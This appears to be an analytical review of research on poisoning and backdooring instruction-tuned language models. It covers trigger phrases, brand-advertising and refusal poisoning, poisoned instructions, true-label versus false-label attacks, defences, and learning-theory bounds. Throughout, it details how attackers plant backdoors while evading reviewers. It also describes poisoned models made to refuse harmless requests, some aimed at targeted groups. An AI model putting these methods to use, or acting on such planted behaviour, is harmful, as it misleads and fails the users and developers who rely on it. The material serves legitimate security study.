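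A response that mentions the brand may or may not be correct. In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, a poisoned model suggested a McDonald's-themed dinner party, which is a reasonable idea. It also listed McDonald's among Sweden's most famous companies, which is wrong. Both answers count equally towards the attack's success, but a reviewer who saw them in training data would have grounds to reject only the one about Sweden.

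A refusal is the weakest candidate for a correct response. One poisoned model declined to name the largest US state on the grounds that it had no real-time information. The response is fluent and on topic, but its reason is bad and it doesn't answer the question. The study counts refusals as clean-label because they respond to the instruction. A needless refusal fails the stricter standard of a plausible response, which has to answer the instruction. It might still get past a hurried reviewer, since the wording is familiar from ordinary chatbot refusals.

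A political answer can be one-sided because of what it leaves out, even if every sentence in it is true. To recognize this, a reviewer needs to know what a balanced answer would look like, and ordinary models don't reliably provide one. The unpoisoned Alpaca gave positive answers to 82.5% of Yan and colleagues' questions about Biden and negative answers to none. An attacker who made such a model more critical of Biden could claim to be correcting its bias.

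Code is usually judged correct if it works. The planted line in Yan and colleagues' experiment only printed a fixed word, and the poisoned model solved 12.8% of the programming problems, compared with 9.8% for the clean one. Automatic tests of what a function returns would accept such code. A person reading it would probably notice the line at once, although it is the least misleading of the four planted responses.

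### One example and a whole dataset

A reviewer can check each instruction-response pair for fluency, relevance and truth, but a pair's effect on the model also depends on the rest of the data. For example, several hundred answers that recommend the same restaurant can train the model to promote it, even if each answer is unremarkable on its own.

Jia and Wu varied how often their annotation marked the right option but kept every training answer correct. On a set of science questions, a model trained with an annotation that was always right followed it to a wrong option 94.6% of the time. A model trained with an annotation that was right half the time did so 5.3% of the time. A question with the annotation beside the right option looks the same in both datasets, so a reviewer could not tell from that question alone which model its dataset would produce.

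Even a large batch of examples can look harmless when separated from the rest. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German and were good answers to requests for numbers. A second model trained on them never replied in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists, written for other users without the German instruction, and trained the model again. This time it replied in German to 72% of the test prompts that mentioned Michael. A developer who had tested only the original 5,000 lists would have found nothing wrong.

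## How much does an attacker lose by using only true labels?

Wan and colleagues measured how much an attacker loses by using only correctly labelled examples, such as favourable reviews marked "positive". With 100 poisoned examples, a model misclassified 92.8% of the test texts when the labels were false and 55.6% when they were true. A 2026 comparison on newer models found a gap of only a few percentage points for ordinary classification, where the model picks one of a few fixed labels.

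### The first comparison

The 2023 study used Tk-Instruct models with between 770 million and 11 billion parameters. These are versions of Google's T5 language model tuned on many tasks with written instructions. The researchers trained them on ten datasets, half about sentiment (whether a review is favourable) and half about toxicity (whether a comment is abusive), and put poisoned examples into five of the ten.

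Each dataset supplied only about 500 examples, so 100 poisoned examples made up roughly 2% of the training data. Using 400 raised that to 7 or 8%, far more than the 1% that Yan and colleagues mainly used.

The researchers tried to make models read the name "James Bond" as positive in every task. In a toxicity task, "positive" means harmless. They tested the attack on thirteen datasets that the models had not trained on, four about sentiment and nine about hate speech, threats, insults and similar abuse. They inserted the name into texts with negative labels and counted how often the model called them positive. For example, the attack succeeded if the model classified a threat containing the name as harmless.

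| Poisoned examples | Labels | Texts misread as positive |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | False | 92.8% |
| 100 | True | 55.6% |
| 200 | True | 71.6% |
| 400 | True | 77.6% |

The 770-million-parameter model reached only 24.8% with true labels. Size also mattered with false labels. The three-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of these errors as the smallest one. The trend flattened above three billion parameters only because the model of that size was already wrong nearly every time.

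### Why a correct label can mislead a model

Suppose a dataset has 20 reviews that mention a certain name, 10 favourable and 10 unfavourable, so the name doesn't help predict the label. An attacker then adds 100 favourable reviews that mention the name, all labelled "positive". Now 110 of the 120 reviews with the name, or 92%, are labelled "positive". Every label is correct, but the name now helps predict the label, so training strengthens the model's association between the name and "positive". When the model later reads a hostile review that mentions the name, the hostile words count towards "negative" and the name counts towards "positive". If the name counts for more, the model misclassifies the review.

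False labels train a model to rely on the trigger name more strongly than true labels do. If the model already gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 for a glowing review, its loss on that label is about 0.05, and learning about the name can barely reduce it. If a scathing review is labeled "positive", the model might give that label a probability of 0.05, for a loss of about 3.0. Relying on the name is one of the few ways to reduce that loss, because nearly all the words in the review point to "negative".

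Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, give much the same explanation for why truly labelled versions of existing attacks work less well than the originals. In their experiments on BERT and three other small models, choosing the texts carefully worked significantly better than picking them at random, so part of the loss depends on the attacker's effort. Wan and colleagues also chose their examples for their expected effect, so a less careful attacker might not reach 55.6%.

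The attacker also needs to fit the trigger into a text without distorting the text's meaning. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives this as the main reason clean-label attacks are difficult. A clumsy insertion could alert a reviewer or change the text so much that its label is no longer true. A person's name is fairly easy to place because it can appear in almost any review.

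True labels should also work less well on a name that already appears in many honest examples, both positive and negative. If the dataset in the toy example already had 1,000 reviews with the name, half of them favourable, the same 100 additions would raise the positive share only from 50% to about 55%. Such an effect would fit Jia and Wu's finding that a model largely ignored an annotation that was right only half the time, but Wan and colleagues didn't test for it.

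### How high is the price?

With 100 examples, using true labels instead of false ones reduced the attack's effect by 37 percentage points, to about 60% of what false labels achieved. Adding a second hundred truly labelled examples recovered 16 points, and the next two hundred recovered only 6. Even 400 truly labelled examples were 15 points less effective than 100 falsely labelled ones. Because the gains shrink as examples are added, the loss can't be expressed as a fixed ratio, such as four true labels for one false one.

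Fendley and colleagues use "efficiency" to mean the relationship between how much data an attacker poisons and how well the attack works. True labels are clearly less efficient in this experiment. How much that matters depends on the attacker. Someone who publishes a whole dataset can include 400 poisoned examples about as easily as 100, but a crowd worker with a limit on submissions can't.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports that the number of poisoned examples mainly determined success when fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo. For the Llama model, this held even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. If true labels behave the same way, an attacker who uses them would need a few hundred extra examples whether the dataset is large or small. But those experiments planted other behaviours, such as switching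 languages, and didn't compare true labels with false ones.

Wan and colleagues consider false labels relevant where a developer collects user data automatically and nobody reads it. If reviewers do read the data and remove every example with a wrong label, false labels have no effect, and an attacker does better with true labels even though they are less effective. The attacker loses the 37 points in order to get past such a review, but the study doesn't measure how often reviewers would catch either kind of example.

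### How much can one study support?

The study is good evidence that correctly labelled examples can plant a backdoor in an instruction-tuned model, but far weaker evidence of how much less effective the attack is when it uses only true labels.

The researchers tested true labels with only one trigger phrase. With false labels they tried several, and all worked to a substantial degree, even the insult "this talentless actor". They also reversed the attack and made "James Bond" read as negative, with a success rate of 81%. Turning an insult into a positive signal would probably be harder with true labels, because the attacker would need texts that contain the insult but are still favourable overall.

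Some of the texts labeled "positive" are borderline. One published example is just a greeting addressed to James Bond. With only clearly positive texts, the success rate would probably have been below 55.6%.

The models went through their small training set ten times, and most of the change in the false-label tests came after three to six passes. Stopping training earlier weakened the attack with either kind of label. Results also varied enough between training runs that the researchers averaged three to get a mostly steady trend for the three-billion-parameter model with false labels.

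The surrounding clean data may also matter, as it did in Clarke and colleagues' experiments, so a different mixture of sentiment and toxicity data could have given a different gap.

### The attack on every task

Wan and colleagues describe a second attack, which makes a model fail at any task when the input contains the trigger phrase. The poisoned outputs in this attack were plainly wrong, because each was either a random word or the trigger phrase itself, whatever the question was. A reader of the training data would easily notice "James Bond" given as the answer to a question about how often a music society awards a prize.

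Across 119 tasks that the models had not trained on, repeating the trigger phrase lowered scores by 39.3 points on average, while random words lowered them by 20.0. When the input contained the phrase, the poisoned model's outputs averaged two characters, compared with 27 for an unpoisoned model. Without the phrase, the poisoned model did as well as the unpoisoned one.

None of this is evidence about plausible responses. The paper concludes that attacks can succeed with as few as 100 correctly labelled examples, but that is true only of the classification attack. Its warning that larger models are easier to poison doesn't hold for the second attack either, where the 11-billion-parameter model lost fewer points (25.0) than the 770-million-parameter model (36.9).

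### Changing only the instruction

An attacker can also leave the text and label unchanged and alter only the instruction, the part of the training example that tells the model what to do with the text. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2024) did this in *Instructions as Backdoors*, so their labels were exactly as true as those in the original dataset.

The altered instruction works as the trigger. Because the labels are unchanged, the attacker can link the instruction to one answer only by choosing which examples carry it. If it appears only with favourable reviews, for instance, it predicts "positive" just as the name did in the toy example.

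The attack worked more than 90% of the time on four widely used datasets. The poisoned models also showed the backdoor behaviour on 15 generative datasets without further training on them, and an attacker could apply the poisoned instruction directly to many other datasets. The backdoor resisted continued fine-tuning, but Xu and colleagues found that training on human feedback, or showing the model clean examples, might weaken it to some degree.

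A rate above 90% with true labels is much higher than 55.6%, but the two experiments differ in several ways. A name is a small part of a review, and other reviews may mention it with the opposite label. An altered instruction may appear nowhere in the honest data, so no honest example weakens its link to the label. The attacks also threaten different people. Anyone who writes about James Bond sets off the name attack by accident. The instruction attack requires somebody to use the attacker's instruction, which ordinary users would do only if they had picked it up somewhere, perhaps from a shared collection of prompts.

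Checking the labels would turn up nothing, but a reviewer who read the instructions might also notice the altered one, because it is oddly worded and always comes with the same answer.

### Does the gap persist on newer models?

*HalluProbe* (2026), which deals with models that handle both images and text, repeats the field's long-standing view that clean-label backdoors are generally weaker than dirty-label ones but harder to detect.

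Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, compared attacks that use only true labels with attacks that use false ones, on three open models with seven to nine billion parameters. They used AG News, which involves sorting news stories by topic; SST-2, which involves judging whether film reviews are favourable; and LLM-LAT, a safety dataset. They tried three triggers on each dataset: a rare token, an ordinary phrase and a style of sentence. The table gives the average attack success rate over the three triggers.

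| Model | AG News: false / true | SST-2: false / true | LLM-LAT: false / true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.6% / 97.5% | 100.0% / 96.3% | 97.2% / 93.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.7% / 97.2% | 99.9% / 96.0% | 72.0% / 84.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6% / 97.4% | 99.9% / 98.8% | 93.1% / 90.4% |

On the two classification datasets, false labels still did better than true ones, but only slightly. They did better in 13 of the 18 combinations of model, dataset and trigger, tied in four and did worse in one, by 0.2 points. The largest gap was 8.2 points and the average was 2.6, compared with 37 in the older study.

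Using only true labels may still weaken the attack in a way these results can't show, because false labels succeeded nearly 100% of the time and had no room to do better. Two attacks can look alike at this ceiling even if one needs far fewer poisoned examples to reach it. To measure the difference, someone would have to lower the number of poisoned examples until both attacks began to fail. The paper's description of its training set-up gives the learning rate and the number of passes over the data but no poisoning rate, so it's hard to say how far above that point the experiments were.

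The gap also varied with the trigger. On the two classification datasets, it averaged 0.7 points for the rare token, 2.6 for the phrase and 4.6 for the style. This may be because unpoisoned examples compete with the attacker's. A meaningless token appears in hardly any unpoisoned examples, whereas phrases and styles can overlap with ordinary text. If so, an attacker loses more by using true labels when the trigger is something people use naturally, which is also when a backdoor affects the most users. However, the differences are small and near the ceiling, so they are only suggestive.

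On the same two datasets, true labels also reduced the models' accuracy on clean inputs by about one percentage point on average, while false labels left it almost unchanged. A developer would be unlikely to notice such a small drop.

Results on the safety dataset are less consistent. With the phrase as trigger, attacks on the Llama model succeeded 91.2% of the time with true labels and 64.5% with false ones. On the Qwen model, true and false labels did equally well with two triggers, and false labels did 8.3 points better with the third. For Gemma with the rare token, the paper reports 93.8% for false labels in one table and 73.8% in another, so it is unclear whether they did better than true labels, at 82.4%. The meaning of a true label is also less clear here, because Zeng and colleagues use "labels" to mean kinds of behaviour in safety tasks.

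The study also examined the models with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features. With false labels, the largest group of the most influential features (47%) became strongly active only when a poisoned model read the trigger. With true labels, that group shrank to 21%, and the largest group (46%) was features that a clean model also used on ordinary text. A backdoor from true labels seems to overlap more with what the model normally does.

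Which attack works better can depend on the developer's choice of defence, and this could matter more to an attacker than a few points of success. On the Llama model, two published defences, BEEAR and CRoW, cut the success rate of the false-label attack to about 17% and 16%, but the true-label attack still succeeded about 90% of the time. A third defence, RepGuard, left the false-label attack at 92% and cut the true-label attack to 31%. The exact figures need some caution, because the tables on these defences list identical undefended success rates for all three models, while the main results differ from model to model.

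The three models date from 2024 and are much weaker than the leading models of 2026. Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for the newer models. Zeng and colleagues also limit their findings to classification-style settings and leave open-ended generation to future work.

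## What does learning theory say about poisoning with true labels?

Learning theory can cover every possible attack, not just those tested in experiments, but only for simplified learning problems. For classification, it shows that an attacker who adds only correctly labelled examples can do little to a model's overall accuracy, but can sometimes force a mistake on almost any input they choose. The proofs assume that each input has one right label, but most instructions don't have a single right response.

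### Learning with a guarantee

Most of this work uses a framework called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learning algorithm receives n labelled examples, drawn independently from some source, such as the email reaching an office. It picks a rule from a fixed set of candidates, called the hypothesis class. The class is PAC learnable if some algorithm, given enough examples, will with high probability pick a rule whose error rate on new examples from the same source is below any chosen level above zero. Most of the results below also assume that one of the candidate rules labels everything correctly.

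The amount of data the algorithm needs depends on the VC dimension of the class, d, which is the largest number of inputs that the candidate rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "spam if the email has more than k links" have a VC dimension of 1. For example, no such rule can classify an email with three links as spam and one with eight as legitimate. If a rule fits all n training examples, its error on new ones is at most about d/n, ignoring a logarithmic factor. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, that is about 0.1%.

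Now suppose an attacker adds correctly labelled examples. Any rule that fits the enlarged set also fits the honest examples, so the same bound applies. The attacker can change which fitting rule the algorithm picks, but all of these rules are nearly right on average. As Blum, Hanneke and colleagues point out in *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (2021), the attacker therefore can't raise the overall error rate much.

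The argument applies to algorithms that pick a rule fitting all the data. Some algorithms combine rules instead. Edelman and Goel (2026) report in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that Larsen and colleagues showed a few of these can lose their optimal error rates when correctly labelled examples are added.

This protection does not extend to any single input. Two rules can both be 99.9% accurate and make their mistakes on different inputs. To change the result for one input, an attacker only has to steer the algorithm to a rule that is wrong on that input. Shafahi and colleagues' attack on a single picture of a fish fits this pattern.

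### Tampering with a random share of the data

*Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2017) studies an attacker who can replace each training example, with probability p, with any correctly labeled example. They call these attacks "defensible" because the attacker can always claim that a replacement came from the same source as the rest of the data. That claim holds for each example separately, but not necessarily for all of them together. If the attacker submitted the same email a hundred times, each copy would be defensible, but the hundred together would look odd.

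They prove that PAC learning usually still works under this attack for any constant p below 1, provided that some candidate rule fits the data. About (1 − p)n honest examples remain. Chance decided which ones, so they are still a fair sample of the source, and any rule that fits the whole training set must fit them. With 10,000 examples and p at 0.9, the guarantee is roughly what 1,000 clean examples would give.

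False labels do far more damage. If there are two possible labels and the attacker flips the label on a random half of the examples, each label is as likely to be wrong as right, so no amount of data helps.

Even with true labels, the attacker can make a mistake on one chosen input more likely. Let μ be the probability that a deterministic algorithm gets that input wrong without an attack, taken over the random draw of the training data. Some p-tampering attack raises this probability by at least about

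p·μ(1 − μ) / (1 − p + p·μ).

If μ is 10%, tampering with half the data raises it to at least 18%, and tampering with 90% raises it to at least 53%. The guaranteed increase from tampering with 1% is less than a tenth of a percentage point. If the algorithm never gets the input wrong, the guaranteed increase is zero. These minimums hold for every deterministic algorithm, so an attack designed for a particular one may do better.

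In a weaker version of the attack, the attacker can only discard an example and draw a fresh one from the honest source. Tampering with half the data this way still raises a 10% chance of error to about 14%. The attacker influences the training set only by rejecting examples, so every example left in it comes from the honest source.

Attackers gain much more when they can choose which examples to replace. Blum and colleagues describe later work in which such an attacker can raise the probability of one chosen error from a small value to nearly 1 by replacing about √n of the n examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 10,000 examples, √n is 100, or 1% of the data.

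This kind of choice can also defeat PAC learning as a whole. The example in the proof by Mahloujifar and colleagues, restated in terms of email, has 20 equally common kinds of email. Nineteen are legitimate, and the filter has to learn whether the twentieth is spam. The attacker may replace 10% of the training examples after seeing them, and swaps every email of the twentieth kind for a legitimate one of another kind. The filter never sees the twentieth kind, so it has to guess. If it guesses wrong, it misclassifies 5% of all email, however much data it trains on.

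Every label in that training set is true, and the damage comes from the examples the attacker removed. Someone who publishes an altered copy of a dataset can delete examples, but a crowd worker who contributes new ones can't.

### Forcing one chosen mistake

Blum and colleagues consider an attacker who can only add examples, but any number of them. The attacker knows the training set, the true rule and the input they want the model to get wrong. The attackable rate is the probability that a randomly drawn input x is one on which the attacker can succeed. For a deterministic algorithm and a training set S, it is

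P(some correctly labelled set A makes the model trained on S and A misclassify x).

Since A can be empty, the attackable rate is never lower than the ordinary error rate. It can be much higher, as an example with intervals shows.

Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and each candidate rule labels the numbers in one interval positive and all others negative. The interval may be empty, and for the true rule it is, so every number is negative. The training set contains 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, all correctly labelled negative.

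One algorithm picks the shortest interval that fits the data. With no positive examples, it picks the empty interval and labels everything correctly. Adding more negative examples doesn't change its choice, so its attackable rate is zero.

Another algorithm picks the longest interval that fits the training examples. The examples leave gaps of length 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, so it labels everything between 0.5 and 0.9 positive. Suppose the attacker wants it to mislabel 0.3, which lies in the second-longest gap, between 0.2 and 0.5. The attacker adds one example, 0.7, with its true label. This splits the longest gap into two pieces of length 0.2, so the algorithm now picks the interval from 0.2 to 0.5 and labels 0.3 positive.

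The attacker needs nine added examples to make the learner get 0.95 wrong, because they have to cut every other gap into pieces shorter than 0.1. The same method works for every number that isn't in the training set, so the attackable rate is 100%.

If all numbers are equally likely, adding 0.7 also lowers the algorithm's overall error from 40% to 30%. A developer who measured accuracy before and after the attack would think the new example had helped.

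Both algorithms fit the training data perfectly, and their ordinary error shrinks as honest data accumulate. The first is safe because its interval is never too long, and adding a correctly labelled example can only extend it towards the true interval.

### Straight-line rules

For some hypothesis classes, no algorithm is safe from poisoning with true labels. Blum and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers in two or more dimensions. These classifiers separate two labels with a straight line, or with a flat surface in higher dimensions.

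Their proof is easiest to picture on a sphere. All the honest examples lie on one circle and are positive, and the rest of the sphere on one side of that circle is negative. To attack a target point on the circle, the attacker draws a second circle that touches the first only at that point, and adds as many examples from it as there are honest ones. The true label of these added examples is negative. The algorithm cannot tell which circle the honest examples came from, and a linear rule can assign the target to either, so whatever the algorithm does, it will misclassify the target about half the time.

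This construction is artificial because it puts every honest example exactly on the boundary between the labels. If there is a gap between the two labels, a learner can achieve a low attackable rate, but in the worst case the amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

The support vector machine, a standard method, has this problem even when the attacker adds a single example. By the paper's formula, reaching an attackable rate of 5% takes at least about 160,000 training examples in 2,000 dimensions and about a trillion in 4,000. The data needed for ordinary accuracy grows only in proportion to the dimension. These figures are for data chosen to be difficult, so real data may be much easier. Still, Shafahi and colleagues' one-image attack worked best when they retrained only a network's last layer, which amounts to training a linear classifier.

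### When the attacker can add only a few examples

Defense is easier if the attacker can add at most t examples. Blum and colleagues show that about d·t/ε training examples, ignoring a logarithmic factor, are enough to bring the attackable rate down to ε. For some classes, no algorithm can do much better. A defender who expects twice as many poisoned examples therefore needs about twice as much data.

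Their method splits the training data at random into 10t + 1 blocks, trains a separate classifier on each and takes a majority vote. With t = 50 there are 501 blocks, and a dataset the size of Alpaca would put 103 examples in each. The majority is wrong only if at least 251 classifiers are wrong. The attacker can poison at most 50 blocks, so at least 201 of those classifiers must have been trained on clean data. This is unlikely for most inputs if each block contains enough data to learn from.

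The same method works when the poisoned examples have false labels. Blum and colleagues conclude that, in the worst case, true labels don't make the defender's problem fundamentally easier when t is limited, though they may help the defender with particular algorithms or classes. The large gap Wan and colleagues measured between true and false labels therefore reflects their models and data, and there is no theoretical reason to expect it everywhere.

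Other results measure the attacker's budget as a share of the data, and allow false labels. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) shows that a defender can keep most individual predictions safe if the poisoned share shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. If the share stays constant, the attacker may be able to push the expected error towards 100%. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) finds that the best achievable error is proportional to the VC dimension times the poisoned share. With a VC dimension of 10 and a poisoned share of 1%, that is 10%, up to a constant factor. A language model has billions of parameters and an enormous VC dimension, so the formula gives a figure far above 100% and provides no guarantee.

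Gao and colleagues also attacked four kinds of model on real data. The more accurate models, such as convolutional neural networks, tended to be more vulnerable. The researchers suggest that complex models fit their training data more closely, which makes it easier to cause an error on one input.

The d·t/ε result implies that more data should reduce the attackable rate if t is fixed. This may be compatible with the finding in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs hardly depends on the size of the dataset. One reason is that the d·t/ε result applies to a vote among hundreds of separately trained models, which ordinary fine-tuning does not use. Another is that the attackable rate weights each input by how often it occurs in honest data. If honest data almost never contain a trigger phrase, a model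 can misbehave every time it reads the phrase and still have an attackable rate close to zero.

### If the model may decline to answer

Blum and colleagues left open whether it would help to let an algorithm say "I don't know". Edelman and Goel study this question for an algorithm that labels a stream of inputs one at a time and sees the true label after each. An attacker can insert inputs into the stream. They penalize the algorithm for every wrong answer, and for every "I don't know" on an input the attacker didn't insert.

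In this setting, straight-line rules in two dimensions become learnable. Over T rounds, the combined number of errors grows roughly as T^(2/3), so the share of rounds with an error goes to zero. This is partly because the setting counts a mistake on an honest input only once, though an attacker may use hundreds of insertions to cause it. The low overall error rate does not help someone who needed that particular answer.

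*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it helps to know the distribution of honest inputs. For a class with d = 2 and a million rounds, an algorithm that knows this distribution makes at most 96 mistakes and, on average, declines at most two honest inputs. Without that knowledge, the best balance is on the order of 1,400 mistakes and 1,400 declined honest inputs, ignoring constant factors, even if the attacker has to choose all the insertions in advance.

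### What if there are many right answers?

The theory applies fairly directly to instruction-tuned models that sort texts into fixed labels. In Wan and colleagues' attack, a model could learn to judge every review by its content, or it could learn to call any review that mentions James Bond positive and judge the rest by content. Both rules fit every correctly labelled example unless the data include an unfavourable review that mentions the name. In theory, one such review, correctly labelled, would rule out the second rule. A neural network would probably need more than one, because training weighs examples against each other.

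Open-ended instructions don't fit the assumption that each input has one right label. Blum and colleagues restrict their study to cases where a single rule determines every label, because otherwise it is unclear what "clean-label" should mean. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) proposes a definition of "clean-label" for partly random labels and proves a guarantee for simple threshold rules. But random noise around a correct label is quite different from a question with thousands of good answers.

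*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a model much closer to instruction tuning. In this model, a question can have many correct answers, the training data include one of them, and the algorithm succeeds if it gives any correct answer. The algorithm starts with a list of candidate rules that specify which answers are correct, and one of these rules is true.

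Every rule starts with a weight of 1. The algorithm gives the answer whose accepting rules have the most total weight, then receives a correct demonstration. It discards the rules that reject the demonstration and doubles the weight of the remaining rules that reject its own answer. Because its own answer had at least as much support as the demonstrated one, the doubling never adds more weight than the discarding removes, so the total never grows. But the weight of the true rule doubles whenever the algorithm answers wrongly. After M mistakes that weight is 2^M, which can't exceed the number of original rules, so M is at most the base-2 logarithm of that number.

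With a million candidate rules, the algorithm makes at most 19 mistakes, even if an attacker chooses every question and every demonstration. As with single labels, an attacker who can only give correct demonstrations can't stop the algorithm from learning to answer correctly.

Instruction tuning doesn't use this algorithm. It makes the demonstrated responses as probable as possible, and Joshi and colleagues prove that this approach can fail even when every demonstration is correct. Suppose "no" is the only correct answer to every question. However many times the data show "no", they are also consistent with a rule that allows both "no" and "yes", because demonstrations don't show which answers are wrong. A model that fits the data perfectly may therefore still answer "yes" to a new question. The proof concerns idealised models, and real networks may well generalise better.

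A more basic limitation is that the guarantee covers only whether answers are correct. Joshi and colleagues define a correct answer as one that deserves full credit, so a needless refusal would count as a mistake, but a good answer that names a brand would not.

A training set might contain 100 honest answers to a request for a detective novel, spread evenly over ten good books. If an attacker adds 100 answers that all recommend the same one of the ten, that book's share rises from 10% to 55%. A model trained to make these answers as probable as possible will learn to recommend it about that often, but the model's error rate is zero before and after the attack because all ten books are good.

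A guarantee against this kind of slant would have to specify how often a model should give each acceptable answer. Joshi and colleagues deliberately leave that out because they think most users want one good answer and don't care whether the model reproduces the demonstrator's mix of answers. They also note that no algorithm can learn this mix under their assumptions, because those restrict which answers are correct but not how the demonstrator chooses among them. An algorithm that could learn the mix from a poisoned dataset would also learn the attacker's choices.

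## How can acceptable answers teach a model to advertise, refuse or take sides?

There is no theoretical protection against an attacker who only chooses among good answers, because a model that keeps recommending the same good book makes no mistakes. In experiments with such attacks, researchers have used 10 to 25 examples to make models insert a chosen word or recommend a made-up shop in most of their responses to one kind of task. They have also shifted a model's political views on subjects the examples never mentioned, using a few hundred examples.

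### Why a shared slant adds up

Suppose an attacker adds 500 answers that all mention the same restaurant. One is about a dinner party, another about famous companies and a third about a road trip. Training on each answer makes its words more probable, but training on road trip advice has little effect on how the model answers a question about companies. The restaurant is the only thing all 500 answers share, so the changes that make the model more likely to mention it add up, while most of the others don't.

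The training loss strengthens this effect. At each position in a response, training pushes up the model's score for the token that appears there in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that token. An ordinary word with a probability of 0.9 gets a push of 0.1, while the restaurant's name would get a push of 0.99 if its probability were 0.01. In an otherwise fluent answer, much of the correction therefore goes to the words that carry the slant.

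Well-written responses can therefore help the attacker. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* similarly argues that responses written by a language model are already fairly probable, so training can raise their probability further without severely changing how the model behaves.

How far the slant spreads depends partly on which kinds of instruction have slanted answers. If only poems mention the restaurant, the model could learn to mention it just in poems or everywhere. Honest answers to other kinds of instruction make the narrower habit more likely. If every kind of instruction has some slanted answers, the model has no such boundary to learn, though the honest answers still teach it to leave the restaurant out most of the time.

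### Advertising and refusing

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* was an early demonstration of this kind of poisoning, using a method called AutoPoison. The researchers started with 52,000 instructions, each with a response written by GPT-4. They replaced between 1% and 10% of the responses (520 to 5,200) with new ones from GPT-3.5-turbo, without changing the instructions. In one experiment the new responses mentioned McDonald's, and in the other they were refusals with a reason.

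The main models poisoned were three from Meta's open OPT family, with 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. The researchers tested them on about 15,000 human-written instructions from a separate dataset. The models still named the brand in their answers, and did so more often as the poisoning rate rose, so they had learned more than how to respond to particular training questions.

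For comparison, the researchers made cruder examples by inserting "at McDonald's" at random places in the original responses. These affected the models less, probably because a randomly placed phrase has no connection with the words around it, so the model can't learn when to use it. Here the more natural examples were more effective, whereas Wan and colleagues' attack lost 37 points when it was limited to true labels.

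The refusals generalised too. One poisoned model declined to help repair an air conditioner on the grounds that it had no access to the appliance. When the researchers instead trained models on a single stock refusal, the models gave fewer refusals with a specific reason as the poisoning rate rose, because they had mostly learned the stock sentence.

Larger OPT models learned to mention the brand more readily, but the middle-sized one learned to refuse fastest. Among models of about seven billion parameters, Llama 2 was less prone to mention the brand than the original Llama or OPT at poisoning rates up to 5%. Size clearly isn't the only factor, and the comparison includes too few models to separate its effect from differences in training.

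The researchers also tried promoting a little-known restaurant, an invented brand called Snake Emporium and a link to a YouTube video. All three worked, and the invented brand worked best. A model trained on the link recommended the video to a user who asked what would be on the ballot in Wisconsin.

An attacker can also limit refusals to certain people or groups. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) poisoned 2% of a Llama 2 model's training examples, and the model then refused 68% of harmless requests about the targeted groups.

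### What the quality scores missed

The brand examples had a perplexity of 4.86, compared with 3.90 for the original responses and 7.38 for the random insertions. Their loss per token was therefore only slightly higher than that of the original responses, at roughly 1.58 instead of 1.36. MAUVE, which measures similarity to the original set, fell only to 0.80 for the brand examples but to 0.34 for the refusals.

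None of these scores measures whether the answer is useful. When GPT-4 rated examples for quality out of 10, ordinary responses averaged 8.07, brand examples 7.95 and refusals 4.36. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* still considers the refusals hard to find, because they would be mixed with far more clean examples, whose own scores vary by about 3 points. That argument is fair for any single refusal but weaker for several hundred, which would noticeably increase the number of low scores.

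On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the finished 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 25.39% without poisoning and 25.36% with 10% of its data poisoned. Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25%. Since the clean model already scored near chance, we can learn very little from this comparison about whether poisoning damages a capable model. Later experiments on stronger models provide better evidence.

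### Ten examples among a thousand

The attacker in *PoisonForge* has far less data and targets a single task. The researchers took 50 honest examples from each of 20 tasks and added 10 poisoned examples from another task. In the main experiment, that task was to write a poem from a title. The poisoned poems contained a year, an animal, a place or a person's name. The inserted term was either always the same or any member of its category, and it appeared once or five times. These choices give 16 settings, which the researchers tested on 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters.

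The attack success rate averaged 38.8% across all models and settings. Eleven of the twelve models exceeded 70% in their most vulnerable setting, with a maximum of 91.5% for Qwen-3-8B. The exception, Mistral-7B, reached 57.1%. These maximums are far above the average because each is the best of 16 attempts. An attacker who can't test the victim's model first can't be sure of getting the best result.

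Model size made no significant difference. The content of the poisoned examples mattered more. In one setting, the ten poisoned poems mentioned seven different years between them. The models then used 39 different years on average, most of which were not in those poems, so they had learned to mention years in general. With male pop singers, they mostly repeated the two or three names they had seen. The success rate was 77.9% for years but only 12.7% for male pop singers.

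The table gives further averages over the twelve models.

| What the researchers varied | Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Task, at medium length | Poem from a title | 38.8% |
| | Story from a short summary | 22.0% |
| | Story from a list of facts | 12.3% |
| Mentions of a fixed word in each poisoned poem | Five | 57.7% |
| | One | 26.0% |
| Length of the poem, with one mention of a fixed word | 100 words | 33.7% |
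| | 500 words | 26.0% |
| | 1,000 words | 11.4% |

The researchers attribute the effect of length to dilution, since a single word makes up a smaller part of a long response and so contributes less to what the model learns from it. A follow-up experiment that kept the task and length the same supported this explanation.

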